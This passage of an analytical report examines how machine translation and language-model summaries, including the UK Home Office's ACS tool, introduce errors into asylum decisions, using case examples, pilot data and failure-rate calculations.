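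Other research relies on what the participants remember and believe. *Mismanagement and misinterpretations in asylum interviews*, by Ottosson, Angu and Gustafsson, draws on 41 interviews with asylum seekers, interpreters, officials and legal representatives in South Africa and Sweden. The researchers attribute misinterpretation partly to poor interpreting services, and mismanagement to repressive policies and cost-cutting. *Interpreters’ Experiences of Asylum Interviews in Sweden* (2025) is based on interviews with nine interpreters between 2019 and 2022, largely about their working conditions. A Finnish survey, *Experiences of asylum interviews by asylum officials, interpreters and asylum seekers*, asked 62 interviewers, 63 interpreters and 49 asylum seekers mostly closed questions. These studies can explain why interpreting goes wrong, but they can't measure how often it does, because people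 don't notice many of the errors they make or are affected by.

None of these studies measured whether an interpreter's error changed a credibility finding. Researchers would need the audio, an independent translation, the written record and the decision, and would then have to find the decisions that relied on a mistranslated passage. The Cameroonian case comes close, since the researcher recorded both the interview and the appeal, but it is a single case. The link between interpreting errors and refusals is inferred from two separate findings, that interpreters alter content and that officials draw adverse conclusions from small discrepancies. The inference is strong, but nobody knows how many refusals result from interpreting errors. The Swedish counts are also about twenty years old and cover Russian, for which Sweden could presumably find trained interpreters more easily than for, say,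 Dinka.

### Machine translation in asylum files

Machine translation is translation by software, which can be a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general language model prompted to translate. In asylum cases, officials use it in live interviews, as with ICE's real-time service, and to translate documents, as at USCIS. USCIS also told officers to use Google Translate to vet asylum applicants' social media accounts, according to a 2019 ProPublica report cited in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

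Since 12 June 2026, asylum applicants in the Netherlands have given their first written answers in their own language, using questionnaires on a tablet, and software translates the answers for the Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND). According to IND's *Frequently asked questions for interpreters and translators* (2026), no interpreter is normally present at this stage. An interpreter still attends the substantive interview. IND's *The Reception and Preparation for Asylum Applications (OVA)* says that the tablet works in eleven languages and that the applicant finishes by signing an application that states their reasons for seeking asylum. IND aims to complete the stage in a day.

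The tablet replaces two earlier interviews for which IND always provided an interpreter. In IND's *De nieuwe asielprocedure van 2026* (2026), a study of the new procedure before its launch, the planners assume that six in ten applicants can manage without extra help. In the study, lawyers, the reception agency, the return service and the guardianship organisation for unaccompanied minors fear that answers will be incomplete or wrong because applicants enter them alone. The return service points out that a form can't follow up an unclear answer as an interviewer can. Lawyers add that they will meet their clients later than before and so have less chance to correct an early mistake. IND replies that it needs the same information for its own decisions and will change the process if too little comes in.

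The IND has two good safeguards. It keeps the answers in the original language, and an interpreter can settle doubts about part of a translation by telephone. But someone has to suspect an error first, and errors are hard to notice because the applicant usually can't read Dutch and the official usually can't read the applicant's language.

It is not clear what kind of software translates the answers. IND's general account of its use of AI covers a document classifier, a website chatbot, two assistants being trialled and tests of speech technology for transcribing interviews, but not the tablet translation. If IND adopts automatic transcription, software will also take over the typing.

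### Typical errors

Small errors in translating pronouns can seriously distort an applicant's account. Rest of World describes the case of a Pashto-speaking woman who had been refused asylum by a US court. In her interviews, she had said she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator of Afghan languages who worked with her in 2020, compared the documents and found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". Dari uses the same word for "he" and "she", so a person or tool translating it into English from an isolated sentence has to guess which is meant.

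Kinship terms are mistranslated because languages classify relatives differently, and because people refer to relatives with words that also have other meanings. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a woman who wrote in Spanish about abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial term for one's father. Software translated it as "my boss", and her claim at first failed. The mistake made abuse in the family look like abuse at work, which can be a different legal case.

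Dialect makes this worse. In Dari, *māmā* means a mother's brother, but in Iranian Persian it means a midwife, so a system trained mainly on Iranian text could easily choose the wrong meaning. Muhammed Yaseen, another Afghan translator, told Rest of World that the tools he had tested could not translate some Dari words for relatives, or for military ranks that can be vital to the claims of soldiers who fought alongside US forces.

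The Japan Times (2023) reports translations that turned names into months of the year, gave wrong time frames and mixed up pronouns. *Asad*, for example, is both a common man's name and a month in the Afghan solar calendar, running from late July to late August. Years can also be misread. The Ethiopian calendar is seven or eight years behind the Western one, so an Ethiopian who writes that soldiers came in 2013 may well mean 2020 or 2021.

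Handwritten statements by people who rarely write contain spelling mistakes and idioms. On PBS, the journalist Andrew Deck said that idioms, dialects and slang were hard for machine translation in general, and harder in Pashto and Dari. Someone from Respond Crisis Translation told the same programme that the Haitian Creole in CBP One, a US government app for people at the border, contained mistranslations. These errors reach the applicant instead of the official, and can lead the applicant to misread a question and answer it wrongly.

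Nearly all the individual cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, including the I/we case, the "mi jefe" case and the examples in The Japan Times. Another is that of a Brazilian man in immigration detention in California. One of the organisation's translators says in The Star's *AI’s ‘insane’ translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) that his papers were full of "insane mistakes". The organisation provides human translators, so it has an interest in the question, and people come to it when something has gone wrong. The I/we case in a Lowy Institute commentary is the same one. The stories are believable and show how a refusal can happen, but they don't show how often it does. Nor does Yaseen's expectation that reliance on machines would make at least 40% of decisions on Afghan claims incorrect.

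### Why fluent text hides the error

When the source is misspelled or in an unfamiliar dialect, a translation model relies less on the source and more on the patterns of ordinary English. It can then produce a fluent English sentence that means something else. Older systems often left a foreign word or broken grammar where they failed, so readers could at least see where to check.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested whether ordinary readers notice translation errors. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. In each of four rounds, a visitor saw a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two were wrong. One of these translated the Spanish for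 "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages" as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a picture of sticky notes instead of the correct picture of a floor.

Visitors with good Spanish detected every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but missed changes of meaning. The 63 people with no Spanish detected no errors, not even the awkward English that native speakers had caught when the researchers tested the material. Misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right picture roughly ninefold (a fall of 2.18 in log-odds). Many people without Spanish relied on the translation because they had no way to judge it and nothing else to go on, not because they assumed it was right.

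A caseworker has more time, more training and more at stake than a museum visitor, and may suspect a translation because it conflicts with the rest of the file. But Xiao and colleagues told people after every round whether they had chosen correctly, and caseworkers almost never get that feedback. If a caseworker does notice a conflict, the obvious explanation is that the applicant is unreliable.

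### How good the systems were in 2026

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families on 36 languages, including many that asylum applicants speak. The text came from a set of 2,100 sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic, which professional translators had translated into all the languages.

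One of their two main measures was BLEU, which compares the output with a human translation. If $p_n$ is the share of runs of $n$ words in the output that also occur in the human version, and $B$ is a penalty for output that is too short, then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The other measure, CHRF++, also counts matching runs of letters. Bansal and colleagues called a translation usable if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on CHRF++.

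Scores like these are poor at detecting the mistakes that matter most in asylum. Take the sentence "I hid in the cellar until the soldiers left and then walked home", and a translation that is identical except that it begins with "We". Of its 13 words, 12 match, as do 11 of 12 pairs, 10 of 11 triples and 9 of 10 runs of four. The score is

$$100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{12}{13} \cdot \tfrac{11}{12} \cdot \tfrac{10}{11} \cdot \tfrac{9}{10}\right)^{1/4} = 100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{9}{13}\right)^{1/4} \approx 91.$$

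Bansal and colleagues use a scale from Google's documentation, on which a score above 60 means "often better than human". Yet the sentence contains the same error that Mirkhail found in her client's statement.

A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will translate an asylum file accurately, though a poor score is still a reason for caution. Google had the highest scores for most languages. All the systems did well on widely spoken languages such as Spanish, and all did significantly better into English than out of it, especially for languages with little training text. Applicants who must read a translated question or letter therefore generally get a worse translation than officials who read in English.

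| Language | Into English | From English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dari | Google supports it, and Microsoft's scores rose in 2026 | Google's programming interface does not support it |
| Pashto | Supported by at least one service | Microsoft's quality fell sharply in 2025, before a near-universal recovery across languages in 2026 |
| Kurdish (Kurmanji) | Microsoft's scores rose in 2026 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani, a different Kurdish language, instead |
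| Kurdish (Sorani) | Gemini scored highest | Supported by at least one service |
| Tigrinya | Gemini and GPT-5.4 beat Google and Microsoft on the Ethiopian variety | Claude and Gemini do not support it |
| Somali | Supported by at least one service | Microsoft's scores dropped significantly in 2026 |

The results show that coverage has grown quickly. In 2020, more than half of the languages in the set, including Dari and Kurdish, had no commercial system. The test used small, cheap versions of Gemini and Claude, and stronger models exist. But pandemic information is mostly careful, edited prose, with few of the things that cause trouble in an asylum statement, such as relatives, half-remembered dates and a frightened person's spelling.

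Bansal and colleagues also found that OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some of the GPT translations, although the material was only health information. Filters might block asylum statements more often, because these often describe rape, torture and killing. A reader would notice a missing page, but might not notice one or two sentences missing from the middle of a long statement. The applicant would then seem to have left out the worst thing that happened to her.

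Human ratings give a better idea of whether a translation keeps the original meaning. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a system for 1,600 languages, reports people's ratings of how closely translations matched the original meaning, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The new system averaged 3.26 across 15 language pairs when translating from languages with little training text into better-resourced ones, compared with 2.69 for the strongest existing alternatives. It averaged 4.03 between well-resourced languages. An average of 3.26 must still include many sentences with errors.

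*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests translations more directly, by whether somebody can complete a task using them. It names asylum procedures among the high-stakes uses of machine translation, but notes that its tests leave out cultural nuance, demographic bias and the requirements of particular institutions. An asylum version could give caseworkers professional and machine translations of the same statement and compare the contradictions they find.

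### One date, two documents

An Afghan clerk who worked for the old government in Kabul writes in Dari that an armed man threatened him on his way to the office on 20 Asad 1400. A volunteer puts his statement through a translation program, which gives the date as 20 August 2021. The program converted the year correctly but replaced Asad with August, the English month that sounds and looks most like it.

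The month of Asad began on 23 July that year, so the real date was 11 August. The clerk gives the same Afghan date at his interview, and the interpreter converts it correctly. The caseworker has 20 August in the statement and 11 August in the interview record.

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, so according to the statement the clerk was on his way to work for a government that had fallen five days earlier. The caseworker notes that he has given two dates for the central event in his claim and that one of them conflicts with country information, but a single wrong word caused both objections.

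Say the caseworker had thought it 60% likely that the threat happened, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and believes that a liar is three times as likely as an honest person to produce such a contradiction. The odds fall to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.5,$$

or a probability of about 33%. If the caseworker must decide on the balance of probabilities, the threat goes from accepted to rejected. But the program would have changed the date whether or not the clerk was telling the truth. The correct factor is 1, and the probability should have stayed at 60%.

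The clerk would have been better off if the program had left "20 Asad 1400" as it was, because the caseworker would then have had to ask what it meant. The easiest way to find the mistake now is to ask the clerk about both dates at the interview, with the Dari statement at hand. He would probably say that he had given the same date twice, and an interpreter could confirm it in a minute. If the caseworker notices the difference only after the interview, the clerk may first hear of it in the refusal letter.

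### Interpreter or machine

A competent interpreter who hears an ambiguous word for "uncle" will ask which side of the family the applicant means, and one who doesn't know a dialect can say so. Translation software normally returns one version without asking for clarification. A language model could in principle list the ambiguous words, which would be useful, but neither the Dutch tablet process nor the American services are known to include this feature. Current language models can take a whole document into account, so the Lowy Institute commentary overstates their limits when it says that AI can't recognise context. Its point about confusion and hesitation is stronger, because a typed answer on a tablet contains neither.

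If someone disputes an interpreter's translation later, they can ask the interpreter what a word meant and why the interpreter chose the English one, though the interpreter may not remember, may be defensive, or may be impossible to find. A model has no memory of the case, and any explanation it generates is new text. The authority can run the original through the software again, but this works only if it has kept the original and the same version of the software, because the systems change. In Bansal and colleagues' test, the quality of Microsoft's translations from English into almost every language tested fell in 2025 and then rose again, so a translation from one year may not be reproducible in the next.

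Interpreters' errors are also distributed differently from a program's. A tired interpreter may get one date wrong in one interview, but a program that translates the Afghan month Asad as August will shift that month's dates by about nine days for every Afghan whose statement it translates. If each method damages 10 claims in 1,000, the interpreters' 10 may have nothing in common, while the program's 10 may all belong to people from one country or speakers of one dialect. The program's errors are then less fair but easier to correct, because once somebody spots the pattern, the authority can search for every affected file. Interpreters' errors can also cluster, since a country may have only two or three interpreters for a rare language, and a mistaken belief held by one of them will affect many cases.

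The best argument for machine translation is that good interpreters are often unavailable and the usual substitutes are much worse. Requests for Afghan languages at Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, quadrupled in 2022, according to Rest of World. An applicant who can't get an interpreter may have to wait for months, use a relative, or struggle through in a second language like the man from Cameroon. Lawyers face the same shortage. A lawyer with 200 pages of messages in Somali and no money for a translator can use software to find the ten pages that matter and pay a professional to translate those. An applicant who receives an English interview record can use it to look for the interpreter's mistakes. In these uses, a person who knows the case or the language has the final say, and an error is likely to waste time rather than damage the applicant's credibility.

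The argument is weaker where the authority itself relies on the translation as evidence. Software tends to be worst at the languages with the fewest interpreters. In Bansal and colleagues' test, neither Microsoft nor Claude supported Dinka, Nigerian Fulfulde or Kanuri, and very low scores for languages such as Dinka indicated that some language models were inventing text. An official who has no Dinka interpreter may also have nobody to check a machine translation from Dinka. The translation can still help the official decide what to ask. But a difference between two such translations is very weak evidence that the applicant has lied, and the official should not hold it against her until she has had a chance to explain it through someone who speaks her language.

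## Model summaries of the applicant's evidence

The UK Home Office can now put the transcript of an asylum interview, including any interpreter's mistakes, into its summarising tool, ACS. At 300 words a page, a 50-page transcript has 15,000 words, so a 500-word summary would be one-thirtieth as long.

The tool's designers attach a written instruction, called a prompt, to each transcript, and the model follows it to produce a summary. Open Rights Group says the Home Office has refused to release the prompts. Their wording matters because a prompt about why the applicant left would probably produce a summary with little about what happened afterwards.

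Besides omissions and fabrications, a summary can contain distortions, which change the meaning of something the applicant said. In an invented example, a teacher fled after security officers questioned him about his trade union.

| Failure | Transcript | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | "After I left, they went to my mother's house and asked for me" | Nothing about the visit |
| Distortion | "My wife says it was the same car. I didn't see it" | He saw the same car outside his home |
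| Fabrication | He mentions bruises but never a doctor | A doctor treated his bruises |

Any of these errors could damage his claim. If he later repeats that he never saw the car, he will seem to have changed his story. The invented doctor may lead the caseworker to ask why he has sent no medical letter. The visit to his mother may be the only evidence that the officers are still looking for him. Without it, the caseworker could believe everything he says about the past and still find that he would be safe on return.

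### Why omissions are hardest to see

A caseworker who wonders about the doctor can search the transcript for "doctor" and "hospital" and find nothing. The sentence about the car takes longer to check, but the caseworker at least knows what to look for. Nothing in the summary points to the mother's house, so the caseworker can find that omission only by reading the whole transcript and considering whether each answer should have been in the summary.

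References to question numbers would therefore help with distortions and fabrications much more than with omissions. They might falsely reassure readers, since a summary can leave out the visit even when every sentence has a correct reference.

It is also hard to say which omissions are errors. A summary has to leave out most of the evidence, and careful readers may disagree about which details matter. A detail can also become important after the model has written the summary, for example if an applicant mentions in passing a cousin in a militia, and that militia later captures the applicant's home town.

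Even a low rate of omission adds up over a long interview. Say a claim depends on ten facts, and the model keeps each of them 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the summary lacks at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26.$$

A caseworker who conducted the interview may remember a fact missing from the summary. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes a July 2025 survey of caseworkers. Of the 252 who answered, 73% said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim. The summary refreshes an interviewer's memory, but it may be the first account of the claim read by a caseworker who wasn't at the interview.

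Some claims have more than one interview transcript. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.74% of completed interviews needed an additional interview, according to Tuckett. It is not clear how ACS handles these cases. A summary of the first transcript alone would leave out the information the Home Office held the second interview to obtain.

### What research on other records has found

The best evidence on how often models make these mistakes comes from other fields. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in medical notes that language models had written from consultations. The fabrication rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. The clinicians classed 44% of the fabrications as major, against about 17% of the omissions. Better prompts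 and procedures brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for human note-takers.

An asylum interview resembles a medical consultation in some ways, since one person asks questions and another describes what happened to them. But doctors largely agree on what a note should contain, and the patient can usually come back. An asylum applicant may have only one long interview, through an interpreter, and someone who doesn't know the country may not recognize the detail that matters.

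In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to check whether the summaries made broader claims. For example, a summary might change a drug "worked in these patients" to the drug "works", which is easy to miss. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The three worst, which included GPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

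That result matters for ACS because, according to Open Rights Group, the tool uses GPT-4o. Scientific papers differ greatly from interview transcripts, so the percentages don't apply to them. But applicants also qualify their statements, with phrases such as "that time", "I heard" and "some of them". A summary that turns "the police beat us that time" into "the police beat them" makes one event sound like a pattern. If the applicant later describes a single beating, he will seem to have exaggerated earlier.

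A summary can also treat people differently without containing a false sentence. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Models summarised each record twice, once as written and once with the person's gender swapped. Since only the gender differed, any systematic difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

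Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasized health problems more when the record described a man, and more often played down women's needs. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. The bias therefore depends on the model, and an authority can't tell whether the model it has bought is biased without testing it. In social care, a person whose summary makes them sound healthier may get less help. A summary of an asylum claim might similarly make the same threat sound less serious when a woman reports it.

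The swapping method would suit asylum because it doesn't depend on knowing which claims are true. The Home Office could change the applicant's sex or nationality in old transcripts, leaving everything else the same where the story still made sense, and compare the summaries. The ACS pilot used a much cruder test, comparing the outcomes of claims with and without the tool. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledges that the numbers were too small to test fully for differences across all characteristics.

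### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tried ACS in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. One group of caseworkers got summaries and a comparison group did not.

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | May to June 2024 | September to October 2024 |
| Caseworkers with ACS | 60 | 45 |
| Comparison group | 15 | 15 |
| Survey responses from ACS users | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%) |

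Over both phases, the caseworkers with ACS logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95. The evaluators left out the second survey because so few people answered it, but interviewed 11 users after that phase.

The main result was an average saving of 23 minutes (32%) per transcript, a figure Norris repeated to Parliament in March 2026. The Home Office published no margin of error for it. Some users said in interviews that they saved very little time because the summaries had no references to the transcript, so they had to find the passages themselves.

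Technical specialists, the staff who advise on casework and check its quality, reviewed every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. If all 334 logged cases had a summary that passed this check, ACS must have produced about 367 summaries, and the specialists removed about 33.

This filtering affects every other result of the pilot. Users judged the tool without seeing its known failures, because someone had already removed them. The time saving probably also leaves out the specialists' work, since it compares only the time caseworkers spent on transcripts. The choice of cases may also be biased. If ACS failed mostly on long or confused interviews, and those cases then dropped out of the ACS group's log, the group had easier transcripts than the comparison group and would have been faster even without the tool.

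Of the users who responded, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in the summaries' contents. All four percentages match whole numbers out of 26, so the 23% is probably six people. With so few respondents, the true share among all users could plausibly be between 11% and 42%, even if those who answered were typical. When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, Norris gave this 23% along with the 9%. But the 23% measures confidence, and a caseworker can be fully confident in a summary that omits the most important fact in the interview.

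The Home Office tested whether decisions got worse by taking a dip sample, a small selection of finished work that reviewers check for quality. A similar proportion of decisions passed in both groups, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to ACS. The Home Office concluded that the tool neither improved nor harmed decisions.

The pilot was too small to support that conclusion. Tuckett calculated that 54% of decisions in the main adult units were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. With that as a rough baseline, and even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases instead of a sample, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been

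$$1.96\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 \left(\tfrac{1}{334} + \tfrac{1}{95}\right)} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. ACS could have cut the share of satisfactory decisions from 54% to 45% without the pilot reliably detecting it. A reviewer could also link a bad decision to an omission only by comparing the summary with the transcript, and the evaluation describes no such comparison at that stage.

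None of the 11 interviewed users felt that a summary had influenced a decision. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and these users had seen only summaries that passed the specialists' check.

The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits, warning that small pilots give only an indication of what a full rollout would look like and that all its methods relied on self-reporting. It recommended fixing user-reported limitations before a full rollout, then monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages. More detail may exist, but in June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, allowed the department to withhold information about the evaluation of its pilots, as ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) records.

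### Results since April 2026

When ACS went live in April 2026, Norris told Parliament that the approach to ongoing evaluation was still "being set out".

Home Office specialists checked 203 live summaries between April and July. Illingworth reports the results, which became public through freedom-of-information requests. The specialists passed 139 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

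The 139 passes and 45 failures leave 19 summaries unaccounted for. Reviewers most likely flagged these without passing or failing them. Any summary that fails or is flagged goes to second review, so this would have sent 64 summaries there, eight more than the 56 in the figures. The other eight may have been waiting for their review when the Home Office answered the request. This explanation is inferred from the totals, and the Home Office could confirm it or rule it out by publishing the results for each summary.

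What happened to the 19 affects the failure rate:

- If the second review is final, 30 of the 203 failed, or 15%. The eight that may have been waiting could raise this to 19%.
- If the first review counts, 45 failed, or 22%.
- If a failure at either review counts, the figure is at least 22% and could be as high as 32%, if all 19 of the unexplained summaries failed their second review.

The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group cites both 22% and 15%, and notes that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. The two figures overlap, so adding them would double-count.

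The reviewers also seem to have disagreed with each other. If only the 19 were flagged, at least 37 of the 56 summaries in the second review had already failed once. Only 30 failed the second review, so at least seven of those that had already failed did not fail again.

A sample of 203 leaves some uncertainty about the rate among all live summaries. With $\hat p = 45/203$, $n = 203$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

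$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

or about 17% to 28%. This holds only if the specialists picked the summaries at random, and it isn't clear how they picked them. If they concentrated on cases that looked difficult, the overall failure rate is probably lower.

### The pass mark

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. In September 2026 the Home Office explained, in a reply that Illingworth quotes, that a summary fails if reviewers find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Under relevance, reviewers score whether the summary has left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

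Under this scheme, a summary of the teacher's interview could pass even if it left out the visit to his mother's house, because the rest might be correct and still give a caseworker a good first idea of the case. A reviewer could decide that a summary without its most important fact is no use for orientation, and some of the 45 may have failed for that reason. But each reviewer decides whether an omission counts. The 22% therefore can't be read as the share of summaries with a serious error, because some that passed may have serious omissions. The relevance scores would help show how many.

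The 22% is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, mainly because of the pass mark. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary for missing information but, as far as the evaluation shows, could not remove an accurate one because it was unhelpful. The live test is more lenient about omissions and stricter about usefulness. The pilot also covered every summary from two units, while the live figure comes from a sample. Open Rights Group says that error rates have gone up since the pilot. The numbers are higher, but they don't show that the tool has got worse.

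A more important difference between the two figures is that specialists in the pilot removed the bad 9% of summaries, so caseworkers never used them. In live use, nobody checks most summaries first, so caseworkers receive bad ones, whatever the true failure rate is.

### Did the Home Office check only 0.3%?

Open Rights Group says that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. This percentage depends on an estimate, because the Home Office has not published how many summaries ACS has produced. In a similar calculation, Illingworth takes the Home Office's average of 17,515 cases a month, which makes about 70,000 in four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that.

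That estimate is probably too high. ACS went live on 27 April, so it had been running for little more than three months by the end of July. The Home Office also doesn't necessarily produce a new summary for every case it "handles". According to Tuckett, about 58,500 cases were awaiting an initial decision in October 2025, and the number fell below 50,000 the next month. For ACS to have summarised 70,000 cases by July, the Home Office would have had to work through more than that whole queue.

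The number of interviews gives a better idea, because ACS summarises interviews. Tuckett's data include quality scores for 2,566 interviews in the main adult units in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's policy was to sample 2% of interviews, which implies about 128,000 a year, or 10,700 a month. If it sampled more than 2%, the real number was lower. The number of interviews may also have fallen since then. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that Open Rights Group found monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025.

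| Assumption | Summaries by the end of July | Share checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17,515 a month for four months | 70,000 | 0.3% |
| 17,515 a month from 27 April | 55,000 | 0.4% |
| One for each interview, at the 2025 rate | 34,000 | 0.6% |
| The same, reduced by 42% | 20,000 | 1.0% |

The 0.3% figure is uncertain and may be too low by a factor of three. The broader claim still holds, because on any of these assumptions about 99% or more of the summaries had no specialist check.

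The small percentage of summaries checked hardly affects the estimate of the failure rate. A random sample of 203 gives almost the same interval whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The percentage matters much more for individual applicants, since checking someone else's summary doesn't correct their own. If 22% of the 20,000 summaries from the first three months would have failed the check, about 4,400 applicants had a failing summary in their file. A sample of 203 is also too small to give precise failure rates for particular groups. If 4% of applicants speak Tigrinya, the sample would include about eight of them.

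Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found 45 failures in only 203 summaries, so caseworkers must have either missed most failures or not reported them. Some may have thought a weak summary was not worth an email, particularly if they already had the transcript open.

Model-written text can also get into a case through tools other than ACS. In the 2025 survey, only six of the 252 caseworkers had used ACS, which was then between its pilot and its launch, but 38 had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Tuckett also found evidence that people had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. The specialists' checks of ACS would not pick up such text.

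### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says that summaries help caseworkers orient themselves in a case and that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. On that view, a poor summary is a nuisance but shouldn't change a decision, because the caseworker will find the missing fact in the transcript. The pass mark fits this position because it is based on whether a summary is useful for orientation, not whether it could replace the interview. Norris added that regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because it says the tools are still at an early stage.

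This reply is partly right. A summary that fails the specialists' test doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, and nobody has published a case in which an error by ACS caused a refusal. But the lack of published cases is weak reassurance, because applicants aren't told that ACS was used and never see the summary, so they would have difficulty finding such a case.

The reply holds only if caseworkers read the transcript closely enough to notice what the summary leaves out, and the pilot's time saving gives some reason to doubt that they do. According to Illingworth, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed that the routine quality checks do not cover the summary itself. A reviewer can therefore find that a caseworker considered every document without learning that the summary had left out the visit to the teacher's mother.

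The benefit is also uncertain. Besides the fall in decisions, Open Rights Group found that the average time between interview and decision had risen by 29%. These figures are no evidence that saving 23 minutes on each transcript has made the system faster. They don't show that ACS slowed it down either. The queue had shrunk, so there may have been fewer cases ready to decide, and Tuckett found that, before ACS went live, caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year.

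### The Canadian refusal

In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that Canada's immigration department had refused an application because of work that the applicant had apparently never done. The department's defence was much like the Home Office's, although the case was not an asylum claim and involved a different tool. *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, by haroldbasset, summarises the report on the technology site Slashdot.

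The applicant was a health scientist working in Canada, with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department refused her application, saying that the Canadian experience she listed didn't match her current job. It described her duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting".

In a disclaimer on the refusal, the department said that it had used generative AI to help process the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that it had not used generative AI to make or recommend a decision. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. The department maintained that a human officer had made the decision.

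Her lawyer blamed the software for inventing the job description and wanted to see what the officer had seen. He is probably right that the software was involved, since the duties have nothing to do with immunology and the department acknowledged generating some of the text. But the list reads like a real electrician's job, so it could also have come from another applicant's file, through a mistake by either the software or the officer. The department explained who made the decision, but not where the duties came from. The prompt, the generated text and the officer's notes would probably settle that.

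Whatever the source was, the officer's check failed. Anyone who compared the description with the applicant's account of her job should have seen that one of them was wrong. If the department's statement is accurate, an officer verified the text and then relied on it to refuse her.

The applicant could see the mistake because the department had put it in its reasons and she knew what her job was. If the software had left out half of her real duties, the department might have written only that she lacked the right experience, and she would have had much less reason to suspect a faulty summary.

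## Country information retrieved and summarised by models

Unlike the Canadian scientist, who knew her own job, an asylum applicant may never have read the Home Office report on her country, so she may well miss a mistake about what it contains. Most caseworkers know the country only from what other people have written, so they rely heavily on these reports.

### What country information does in a decision

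Caseworkers use country information to assess both an applicant's credibility and the risk they would face on return. Suppose a man says that police arrested him at a demonstration in his home town in March. A report that police broke up a demonstration there that month would support his account, while a report that the town's only demonstration took place in June would count against it. If the caseworker believes him, other reports help the caseworker judge whether the police would still be looking for him, whether the courts would protect him and whether he could live safely in another city.

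The Home Office's *Country Policy and Information Notes* (2026), a guide to how its country team writes CPINs, explains that each note has two parts. One sets out the evidence, with a footnote for every source. The other, the assessment, gives the Home Office's view on whether a particular group is generally at risk, whether the state protects people and whether they could move elsewhere in the country. The assessment may also indicate whether caseworkers are likely to certify a refused claim as clearly unfounded, which rules out an appeal.

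Caseworkers must apply the assessment, but they may decide differently if the facts of a case justify it. The guide defines "in general" as "mostly", "usually" or "typically". A CPIN can therefore report several incidents of persecution and still conclude that a group faces no general risk. An applicant from that group may have a claim that depends on whether she is an exception.

### The standards

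The country team is supposed to examine information for relevance, reliability, accuracy, balance, currency, transparency and traceability. A model that summarises a finished CPIN can undo some of this work, even if everything in the summary is true.

| Standard | What the country team does | What a model's answer may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Lists the topics to research, and changes the list as new issues appear | The passage about the applicant's own group |
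| Reliability | Considers who a source is, how it got the information and why it published it | The difference between a first-hand report and an editorial |
| Balance | Uses several sources where possible and compares them | The source that disagrees |
| Currency | Prefers evidence from the previous two years and states a cut-off date | The cut-off date |
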